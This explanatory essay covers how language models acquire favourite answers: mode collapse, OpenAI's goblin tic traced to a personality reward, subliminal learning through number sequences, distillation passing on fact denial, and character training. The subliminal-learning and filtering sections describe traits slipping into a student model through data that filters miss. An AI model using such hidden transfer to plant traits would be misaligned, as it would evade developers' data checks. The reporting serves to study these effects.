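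### The first reports of mode collapse

The discussion of favourite numbers in language models goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by a researcher writing as janus. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, an early model trained to follow instructions. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. When asked an odd question such as "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 also gave nearly the same reply every time, often with more than 99% probability on each token.

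Training seems to have done more than lower the model's effective temperature. When janus raised the temperature to 1.4, the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. The order of the newer model's favourite numbers also seemed unrelated to the order in the base model. Neither a lower temperature nor typicality bias, as Zhang and colleagues define it, can reorder the answers, so something else must have moved 97 to the top.

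The post originally attributed the narrowing to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from human judgements. janus later added a correction after learning that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples instead of using RLHF. A reply from March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. It did not collapse to 97 on the original prompt, and across four prompts the base model was not consistently the most varied. Commenters objected that next-token entropy misses a lot of the narrowing, because text-davinci-003 wrote much more uniform poems than its predecessor.

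The correction weakens the evidence that RLHF narrows the answers, but reward-based training in general could still do so. Training a model to imitate highly rated samples also moves it toward whatever scores well, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as approximating the same target. The model that started the discussion may therefore have collapsed because of a reward that OpenAI applied when it chose the data.

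The same post repeated a story from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally trained a model too hard to produce positive text, and every story it began ended in a wedding party. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023) used weddings to make an early version of the argument about updates. If "wedding" earns a reward of 1 and "party" earns 0.5, a standard RL method can keep raising the probability of "wedding" toward 100%, even though "party" is half as good. Some readers blamed the example's learning rate rather than the method. In a footnote, the argument's author also reported now thinking that RLHF was less responsible for collapse in language models than it had first seemed.

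### Where the explanation falls short

Open model series provide the main evidence against RL causing most of the narrowing. In the series that Parikh tested, the final RL stage hardly changed how varied the one-word answers were. The formula allows for this if the rewards in that stage concerned mathematics or code, because the reward gap between two trees would be zero and their odds would stay the same. But then RL wouldn't explain these models' favourite trees either. Commercial developers may train for much longer against a wider range of rewards, which would narrow the answers more than in the open models, but these developers publish too little for outsiders to check.

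Even training on open-ended requests doesn't always narrow a model much. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on real user requests with a reward model, using two standard RL methods. The average number of clearly different replies per request was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the method, with a standard error of about 0.25. The replies became somewhat more similar in meaning but more varied in wording. The paper presents collapse as the natural result of common settings, but it found only a little collapse in this test, its most realistic one on a chat model.

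SFT caused most of the narrowing in Olmo's one-word answers, but it needs a different explanation because it trains the model to match examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can leave a model either too repetitive or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. If SFT makes a model repetitive, the most likely reason is that the examples were repetitive, perhaps because a few teacher models wrote them or because someone kept only the best-scoring replies.

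The theory also doesn't explain where the differences between siblings begin. In the gouda example, the 55/45 lean was an assumption. A real lean could come from a sibling's weights before this stage, from accidental preferences in the reward model, or from luck in the early batches.

In models whose intermediate versions are public, comparing the log odds for many pairs of answers before and after preference training should distinguish some of these explanations. If training only sharpens existing preferences, the log odds should all grow in size by roughly the same factor and keep their sign. If the reward itself favours certain answers, some log odds should shift or reverse regardless of which answer the model preferred before. The preference for 7 reported by West and Potts fits the first pattern, and the preference for 97 reported by janus fits the second.

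## How stray rewards and recycled outputs create a favourite

A reward model that scores one harmless word slightly above another can turn the higher-scoring word into a habit, even if nobody meant to reward it. In April 2026 OpenAI traced a habit involving goblins in its models to a reward of this kind. This is the best-documented origin of a quirk so far.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Most of these mentions were in metaphors, and they didn't seem especially alarming at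 the time.

Mentions of "goblin" became much more common with GPT-5.4, but they were spread very unevenly. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. One option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a fashion picked up from the internet should have spread more evenly. The prompt's call for playful language explains part of the difference, although the published part of the prompt mentions no creatures.

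OpenAI had trained the personality using RL, with a reward for replies that suited the Nerdy style. To check this reward, staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward gave higher scores to the replies containing either word. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the advantage, but under a weak KL penalty even a small one is enough to create a favourite.

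This left a third of the mentions unexplained, because they came from responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training with and without the prompt, and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but it changed weights that the model uses for every reply. If training raised a rare word's logit by the same amount under every prompt, we would expect its probability to rise by nearly the same proportion under each. For example, adding 1 to the logit multiplies a small probability by about 2.7, whether it starts at 1% or at 0.01%.

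All this evidence is correlational. OpenAI doesn't describe retraining a model without the reward, which would be the decisive test. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would both raise the score of goblin replies and concentrate them under the one prompt this reward served.

### From a reward to a habit

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded replies happen to contain "goblin", so the word becomes more probable along with the jokes around it. The model then uses it more often in its replies during RL. Some model-written replies later serve as SFT examples, and a model trained on them uses the word even more often.

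Reusing a model's replies as training data makes a word more common only if replies containing it are more likely to be selected, because SFT trains a model to match the proportions in its examples. Suppose 1% of replies mention a goblin, and those replies are one and a half times as likely as others to end up in the next training set. After five rounds, about 7% of replies would mention one. Even without selection, reuse can move a habit out of its original setting. If a developer stores replies written under the Nerdy prompt and later trains on them without it, the next model learns to bring up goblins in ordinary conversation. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its stored replies kept their prompts.

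GPT-5.5 shows that such a habit can outlast its cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's reasoning version. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many examples with both words in its SFT data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Removing a reward stops it from strengthening a habit further, but a model can still learn the habit from replies already in the training data.

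As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex never to talk about goblins or similar creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction became public when OpenAI posted Codex files on GitHub. It appeared twice in those files, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*. A tester could therefore get different goblin counts from the same weights, depending on whether the request went through Codex.

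### Why the prompt didn't contain it

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used SFT rather than RL to recreate the goblin habit in small models and find out when it spreads. They gave a Qwen model the opening line of the Nerdy prompt and an added instruction to mention goblins, had it answer ordinary requests, and kept the replies that mentioned them. They then fine-tuned models on these replies under various system prompts and counted each model's goblin mentions under the prompts it had not been trained with.

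How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60% of replies under that prompt and 51% under other prompts. After training under the Nerdy line, the rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that line than under other prompts, so the habit hardly spread. Across four behaviours and fifteen prompts, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt left the model's internal activations close to their usual state.

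Another of the experiments suggests why the goblins may have spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, although on that evidence a prompt so distinctive should have contained them fairly well. When Zhao and colleagues trained the habit only under character prompts, goblins appeared in 64% of replies under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. When they first trained the same habit with no system prompt, goblins appeared in 46% of replies under other prompts, and later character training raised that to 68%. The character training therefore added about 22 percentage points under other prompts, where it had added almost nothing without the earlier round.

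Something similar could have happened at OpenAI. Once goblin replies had entered the general training data, the effect of each further reward under the Nerdy prompt might have spread more easily to other prompts. This is a conjecture, because OpenAI's models are far larger and RL may spread habits differently from SFT.

Developers can train a model in a way that limits the spread. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty for changing the model's replies when it had no system prompt. In the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant, the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 51% to 6%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed above 60%.

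### A preference hidden in numbers

OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", but training data can also pass on a preference without containing any word related to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download.

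The experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves, say, pandas and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the panda prompt. A control student learns from numbers that the same model wrote without any such prompt. Both students then answer questions about their favourite animal.

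The student trained on the panda teacher's numbers names pandas more often than the control does. Some effects are much larger. When the teacher's prompt concerned Donald Trump, a Qwen student named Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. The number sequences look innocuous, and a simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's from the control's.

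Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason, which applies to a teacher whose weights differ slightly from the student's. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + δ, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs on the number task. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jδ. If the student takes one small training step toward those outputs, with squared error as the penalty and η as the step size, its weights change by

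Δθ = η JᵀJδ

To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, take the product with δ:

δ · Δθ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the task, and the same weights also determine its answers about animals. A student that started from different weights would have a different J, and the result could be negative. The argument doesn't guarantee that any particular preference will strengthen, because the student moves only partly in the teacher's direction. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs only in its prompt, though some researchers think the student in effect learns a substitute for the prompt.

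### When the effect fails

Subliminal learning happens, but not reliably. In van der Weijden and colleagues' replication, Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that were told to love those animals. Ministral showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) likewise found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models.

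How strongly the student shows the preference also depends on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 9%.

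Nief and colleagues attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions it can change. They found no effect when they trained all the weights, as developers often do for their main models.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that this conclusion was too strong. When students were trained on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, one that had all its weights trained named cats 3% of the time, while one trained with a rank-1 addition did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. Feng and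 colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a few thousand sequences one by one, but when there are more, a general change such as a preference for cats becomes the simpler way to fit the data.

### How much must the models share?

Cloud and colleagues concluded that a teacher model can pass on a preference through numbers only if the student comes from the same base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small open models whose developers had varied the initial random weights and the pretraining data separately. They counted a student as affected only if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

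| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 points |
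| OLMo: different initial weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect several times stronger. Shared pretraining data has little effect by comparison. Some of the largest rises between different Pythia models came after training so long that the student's general language ability had suffered.

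The shared base matters less if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text, as small models often do when trained from larger ones. When Tang and colleagues used this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including pairs of different sizes. One reason is that the teacher's list of likely next words can include "bear" even where the text has nothing to do with animals. When the researchers left animal names out of the probabilities used for training, almost none of the preference passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to one with 410 million.

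### Quirks in ordinary replies

Developers do train assistants on other models' replies. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026), a Qwen model denied many documented facts when asked about topics such as Tiananmen. Conmy collected its answers to 20,000 ordinary requests and used them to fine-tune a small Llama base model. A filter for topics sensitive in China removed only four examples. The fine-tuned model still denied about 35% of the documented facts, compared with about 1% for Llama before fine-tuning.

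These two models come from different companies, so a shared base model can't explain the transfer. Ordinary prose can carry faint hints of a trait that numbers can't, and Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that general political content contributed. Adding 660 requests about China with honest answers cut the rate of denial to about 5%, after deleting bad examples had not worked. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also reports that filtering SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

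OpenAI's task was easier when it filtered out creature words, because the habit it was targeting was the use of those words. If a developer deleted every "gouda" from a teacher model's replies, a student model trained on them might still pick up some of the teacher's preference for gouda, particularly if both had the same base model.

### What recycling does to siblings

Training on another model's outputs usually makes the two models more alike. If a developer trained every sibling on replies from the same older model, they could all pick up its stray favourite. Recycled outputs can make siblings differ only if the siblings are trained on different replies. One might learn from a model with the goblin habit, while another learns from an earlier model or from people. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3, for example, learned from replies by different sets of models.

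How much a preference spreads through recycled outputs depends on how the models are related. Two assistants built on the same base model could pick up each other's preferences from training on each other's outputs, even when the text is unrelated to those preferences. Models of different sizes can't have the same weights, so unrelated text should transfer much less between them, unless the smaller one is trained on the larger one's output probabilities. Outsiders can't tell whether a given favourite spread this way without knowing which outputs each model was trained on.

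### A habit is not yet a favourite

In the goblin case, a word turned up unprompted in metaphors, which is different from an answer to a question about preferences. Raccoons and pigeons were among OpenAI's tic words, but neither was the top answer when Bruckner asked GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for a random animal.

The subliminal learning experiments do test for favourites, but here too a student model's stated favourite can differ from the one that shows up in its other replies. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet brought up the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests. The teacher in these experiments is also told to love something. A model that prefers gouda by only 55 to 45 would presumably leave a much fainter trace in its outputs.

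One traced case can't show how often stray rewards create favourites. OpenAI investigated because goblins are conspicuous and employees kept reporting them, but a reward that slightly favoured gouda would probably go unnoticed. A developer could run the same audit for cheese by taking pairs of replies that differ only in the cheese they name and checking which one the reward model scores higher.

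## What character training adds

OpenAI created the goblin reward to give one optional personality its style. Developers also train their assistants to have a default personality, a process often called character training. The texts that guide this training describe values and manners and rarely mention preferences as minor as a favorite cheese. But a model with a definite character could come to prefer the cheese that such a character would like.

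### How Anthropic trains a character

Claude 3 was the first Claude model to go through character training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), staff started with a list of traits written in the first person, such as "I like to try to see things from many different perspectives". Claude wrote sample user messages relevant to these traits, including questions about values and about Claude itself. With the list of traits available to it, Claude then wrote several replies to each message and ranked them by how well they fit the character. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings and used it to train Claude. People wrote none of the replies, but researchers checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour and adjusted the traits by hand.

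Anthropic tried to avoid giving Claude "narrow views or opinions" and preferred broad traits, so a favourite cheese would be an accident, but the training method could still produce one. A question about Claude could be about food, and Claude would have to rank the replies even if they differed mainly in the cheese they named. If it tended to rank replies naming one cheese higher, the preference model could learn to reward that cheese slightly, much as OpenAI's Nerdy reward favoured goblins.

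Newer models train on a much longer text, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which explains in more than eighty pages how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Askell and colleagues hope Claude will be curious, warm, playfully witty, direct and honest. They also warn that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is. If Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, for example, it might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the user. The same kind of inference, from a few behaviours to a whole character, could link a model's character to a preference for a particular cheese. Askell and colleagues also expect some of Claude's character not to fit the document, because their training methods are "imperfect and imprecise".

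### An open recipe

Anthropic has not disclosed its full character training method, so outsiders can't repeat it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published a version that anyone can run in *Open Character Training* (2025). They started from the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and trained each toward eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic, a loving and a malicious one. About ten first-person statements define each character.

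In the first stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the statements and answers a set of prompts in character. The student model answers the same prompts without the statements. DPO then trains the student to favour the larger model's replies over its own.

In the second stage, the student writes about itself. It gives 1,000 replies to each of ten prompts, one of which asks for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 texts completes the training. The aim is for the model to invent and learn finer details of the character than the original statements contain.

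This is the most direct way for a character text to create a minor preference. A biography could easily mention a favourite food, and SFT could then teach the model to repeat that invented detail in ordinary answers. Maiya and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that the second stage makes the character harder to dislodge. They had the original Llama write an out-of-character first reply, asked the trained model to continue, and used a classifier to identify the character from the continuation. The classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.79 after the first stage alone and 0.95 after both.

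Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits each model prefers. A system prompt offers the model two traits out of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answers a real user's request, and a judge model identifies which trait it chose. From 25,000 such choices, they calculated Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry strengths on a rescaled axis. A trait rated 400 points above its rival is ten times as likely to be chosen.

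Before character training, Qwen leaned toward methodical and formal manners, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and even anxious. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After all three were trained on the same text describing a loving character, the average was 0.87. Their ratings were also more spread out, which means their preferences were stronger. Some of the agreement may come from GLM 4.5 Air, which was both the teacher for all three models and the judge.

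### From a character to a cheese

People's tastes are correlated, so a model that has read enough about people can guess one taste from another. In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, guive describes asking a model to play a character from a 300-word description, which mentioned that she was half French. The model brought up wine and cheese in its first reply, although nobody had mentioned either.

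The essay argues that fine-tuning has the same effect through subtler hints. Using the phrase "human flourishing" rather than "the progress of civilization" suggests a writer from a particular social background, and the model infers the tastes that go with it. guive thinks Claude's favourite books and other cultural tastes resemble those of an idealised liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley, though Claude's answers varied considerably between attempts but kept the same general flavour. A commenter pointed out that Claude might be guessing the user's background and adapting to it, in which case the tastes would partly reflect guive's own.

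Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a more general mechanism. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text often requires predicting what a person would write. Post-training then refines one character, which they call the Assistant, including its sense of humour, beliefs and preferences. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would reply that way to the prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. This would explain why a model that learned to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, since both suit a nineteenth-century speaker.

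In its strictest form, the idea treats training examples as evidence about the character. If c is a possible character and D is a set of prompts x with replies y, then

P(c | D) ∝ P(c) × Π P(y | x, c)

P(gouda | D) = Σ_c P(c | D) × P(gouda | c)

Suppose a base model gives a 20% probability to characters who name gouda 60% of the time, and 80% to characters who name it 10% of the time. Gouda's overall share is then 20%. The model is then trained on three polite replies about tax returns, each of which the first group is four times as likely to write as the second. The odds of the first group rise from 1:4 to 16:1, and gouda's share rises to 57%, although no reply mentioned cheese.

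But gouda's share can never exceed 60% in this example, however many polite replies the model learns from. Curious, warm and honest people don't all like the same cheese, so knowing that the Assistant has these traits should leave a good predictor unsure which cheese it prefers. This mechanism can therefore explain why a model leans toward gouda, but not why it would choose gouda 99% of the time, unless training narrows the Assistant down to something like one individual with one favourite. Otherwise something else must produce the near-certainty, such as a reward that strengthens the lean. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

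There is evidence that post-training instils preferences. In one experiment, researchers wrote a user's message that promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. Models then predicted the result of the flip. When heads meant a dice problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, its base model typically gave each side about 50%. The preference affected Sonnet 4.5 even though it was completing the user's words rather than its own. But any developer would train a model to avoid the second task, so this preference isn't a matter of taste.

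The mechanism may matter less as post-training grows. Marks and colleagues expect much longer post-training to make models less similar to their base models and to create more opportunities for behaviour that doesn't come from any simulated character. They hadn't seen the idea become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it plausibly could.

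OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives some reason for the same doubt. It describes training a model similar to o4-mini on documents about badly behaved AIs, between pretraining and RL. The documents made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. A taste that a model infers from its character might fade in the same way, or it might survive because nothing in the later training concerns it.

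### Do preferences follow the character?

If a model's preferences come from a character, they should be consistent with each other and change together when the character changes. Anyone testing this has to predict the answers before seeing them, because almost any answer suits some character in hindsight. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's usual random number, 42, would suit a fan of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and Claude Sonnet 5's, 47, would suit a fan of *Star Trek*, whose writers put that number into many episodes.

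Changing a model's identity can change some of its preferences. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two model names after each. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" in 98% of its pairings. This fell to 53%, about chance level, through the API, where no system prompt told it which model it was.

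Adding one line to the system prompt could restore or reverse the preference. GPT-4o favoured GPT in 94% of pairings when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less. Its preference for itself over GPT fell from 99% to 56% when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT. Models also favoured "Kingo", a model Lehr and colleagues had invented, when told they were Kingo.

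Telling models "You are ChatGPT" made them favour ChatGPT, but telling them "You are not ChatGPT" did not, so mentioning the name alone doesn't explain the change. Lehr and colleagues also tried to rule out role-play by telling the models to be neutral, which left Gemini's bias unchanged. This control is weaker because a model that is role-playing could also fail to be neutral.

Since the weights stayed the same, the assigned identity must have caused the change. But a preference for a model's own name follows from its identity much more directly than a preference for gouda does, because nothing about being ChatGPT implies liking a particular cheese. The new identity also came from a prompt rather than from training.

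*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a model that picked up something closer to a taste from fictional characters. Researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 short stories about people helping others with spreadsheets or with emotional troubles. In one version, the helpers' body language suggested that they disliked spreadsheets, though they never said so and still gave good advice. After training on that version, the assistant was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over an emotional one.

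The assistant picked up more from characters who resembled it. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the assistant mostly talked about bees. It also learned more readily from characters with ties to universities such as Yale and Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters with ties to less prestigious ones. This controlled result fits guive's impression of the assistant as an educated professional.

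These results support the idea that preferences belong to a character, although *Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with the persona selection model because all the characters were human. The stories also at least hinted at the preferences, whereas the model would have to work out a preference about cheese that appeared nowhere in its character training.

There is some evidence that character training can change preferences other than the one it targets. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen and two Gemma models on descriptions of a character who dislikes gambling with money and other resources. All four became more cautious and also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards over later ones. Both preferences concern rewards, so they are much more closely related than, for example, honesty and a liking for gouda.

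No widely known experiment changes only the character text and then measures a model's favourites, such as its favourite cheese. The closest case is OpenAI's Nerdy reward, but it produced a verbal habit rather than a favourite answer. Maiya and colleagues have released three models in eleven characters each, which is most of what a proper test would need. Asking all 33 versions the 96 questions of the One-Word Census twenty times would produce 63,360 short answers. If tastes follow the character, a loving Llama should answer more like a loving Qwen than a Llama without character training does, and its answers should differ from a sarcastic Llama's in ways predictable from the two character descriptions.

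The test would also need copies of each character from separate training runs. Fortier and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only the format of a metaphor could change a model's favourite comparisons, so a Llama trained to be loving and one trained to be sarcastic might prefer different cheeses for reasons unrelated to their characters. The test would also have to distinguish which answers a model favours from how much its answers vary, since some community-tuned models in the census looked unusual mainly because their answers varied.

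### Siblings with the same character text

Even if character shapes tastes, character training doesn't easily explain why models from the same developer have different ones. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for all of Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, so Anthropic presumably trains the Opus and Sonnet models of any one period toward much the same character. Maiya and colleagues' results suggest that a shared text should make models more alike. Character training alone would therefore predict that these models have similar tastes, for example in cheese.

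Sibling models still differ in the values they express. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examines a sample of 309,815 conversations about subjective matters, split equally between Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each conversation. The researchers reduced these marks to four scales and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

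Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest and most deferential of the three models. Opus 4.6 leaned toward rigour and brevity, while Opus 4.7 was more cautious and explained more. These differences were small. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 0.38 standard deviations apart on average on the scale from deference to caution. If positions on that scale follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for identical models. By contrast, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 almost never give the same number when asked for a random one.

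Anthropic attributes the differences partly to character training, which varies slightly from model to model, but hasn't traced them to particular decisions. The same models were warmer in Hindi and Arabic than in English and Russian, so a single set of weights doesn't have one fixed profile. Neither finding concerns tastes, such as a favorite cheese, which could be the same in a warm model and a rigorous one or differ between two equally warm models.

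Models may differ most on questions that the written rules don't settle. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as whether an internet company should charge poorer communities less. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each reply from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests, and on more than 70,000 some models favoured a value that others opposed. Models from the same company also often disagreed.

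Zhang and colleagues then compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. All five broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often on the requests that divided the twelve models most. Many of those requests exposed contradictions or vague wording in the specification, which supports the idea that unclear rules let models behave differently. But the researchers caution that pretraining data and other parts of training could also cause the differences. They also relied mainly on Claude models as judges.

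A favorite cheese is an extreme example of what the rules leave open, because no cheese is more honest or helpful than another. Sibling models are therefore free to differ, but the lack of a rule doesn't explain which answer each one gives. Their base models might favor different cheeses before character training begins, or might take on the character to different degrees. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiment, the Gemma models took on almost all of the cautious character and the Qwen models much less, but the two sizes within each family behaved similarly. This suggests that taking on the character unevenly explains differences between companies better than differences between siblings.

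Models that share pretraining data could also diverge if each writes its own replies, rankings or biographies for character training, because one model's slight preference for gouda and another's for brie would enter their respective training data. In its 2024 account, Anthropic says that Claude generates the data but doesn't specify which Claude model.

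## The effects of model size and of chance in training

Developers often release a model family in several sizes, such as Meta's Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (weights). A larger model can learn different things from the same text, which might give it different preferences. Chance could also affect preferences, because training starts from random weights and uses shuffled data. The two causes are hard to separate because models of different sizes can't start from the same weights, so a difference between one small model and one large one could come from their sizes or from their random starts.

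### Llama at three sizes

In a study of travel choices, Huang and colleagues asked nine assistant models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to state probabilities for 300 American airports. They used a temperature of 0.2 and described the traveller by age and education. Across twenty such descriptions, the three Llama models gave widely different probabilities on average.

| Llama models compared | JSD (bits) | Same top airport |
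|---|---|---|
| 70B and 405B | 0.52 | 30% |
| 8B and 70B | 0.68 | 5% |
| 8B and 405B | 0.72 | 20% |

*Converted from natural logarithms. B stands for billions of parameters.*

When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, successive answers typically differed by less than 0.3 bits. The models' top five airports had little in common, with an average overlap of 0.12 or less on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The 70B and 405B models each gave their top airport a probability of about 17%, but their top airports usually differed.

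In the other two families, the gap is 0.20 to 0.40 bits, measured with a single prompt. Measured the same way, the Llama gap is 0.25 to 0.48 bits, so the families are more alike than they appear from the headline figures. Huang and colleagues also tested restaurants and household products, but compared model sizes only on airports.

Some of these models differ in more than size. The 70B Llama model is version 3.3 and the other two are version 3.1, while the largest Qwen model is from a later generation than the other Qwen models. Version can't explain all the differences among the Llama models, because the two 3.1 models are the furthest apart. The post-training of those two models could still have differed in ways unrelated to size.

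A bigger limitation is that these are stated distributions, which can be far from the answers a model gives. All three Llama models could state different distributions and still pick the same airport. The result is good evidence that the models describe travel differently, but weaker evidence that they have different favourites.

### The same data at two sizes

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, ran a cleaner test by training models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on the same mathematical text. The text included three collections of solved problems, each in a recognisable format. The solutions are short programs in TinyGSM, programs in another style in OpenMathInstruct1, and explanations in ordinary English in OpenMathInstruct2. The models could answer a school maths problem in any of these formats, and the researchers could tell which one they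 used.

The researchers then applied RL, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format. Within one pass through the problems, the small model wrote almost only TinyGSM programs. The large model moved to English, even though English had been its rarest format before RL and its TinyGSM programs had been correct more often than its English answers.

RL didn't simply select the large model's most common or most accurate format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to learn to solve problems in English, while the small one relied on simpler code. The 1-billion-parameter models also preferred other formats to TinyGSM when trained on other mixtures, so chance in a single training run is unlikely to explain the result.

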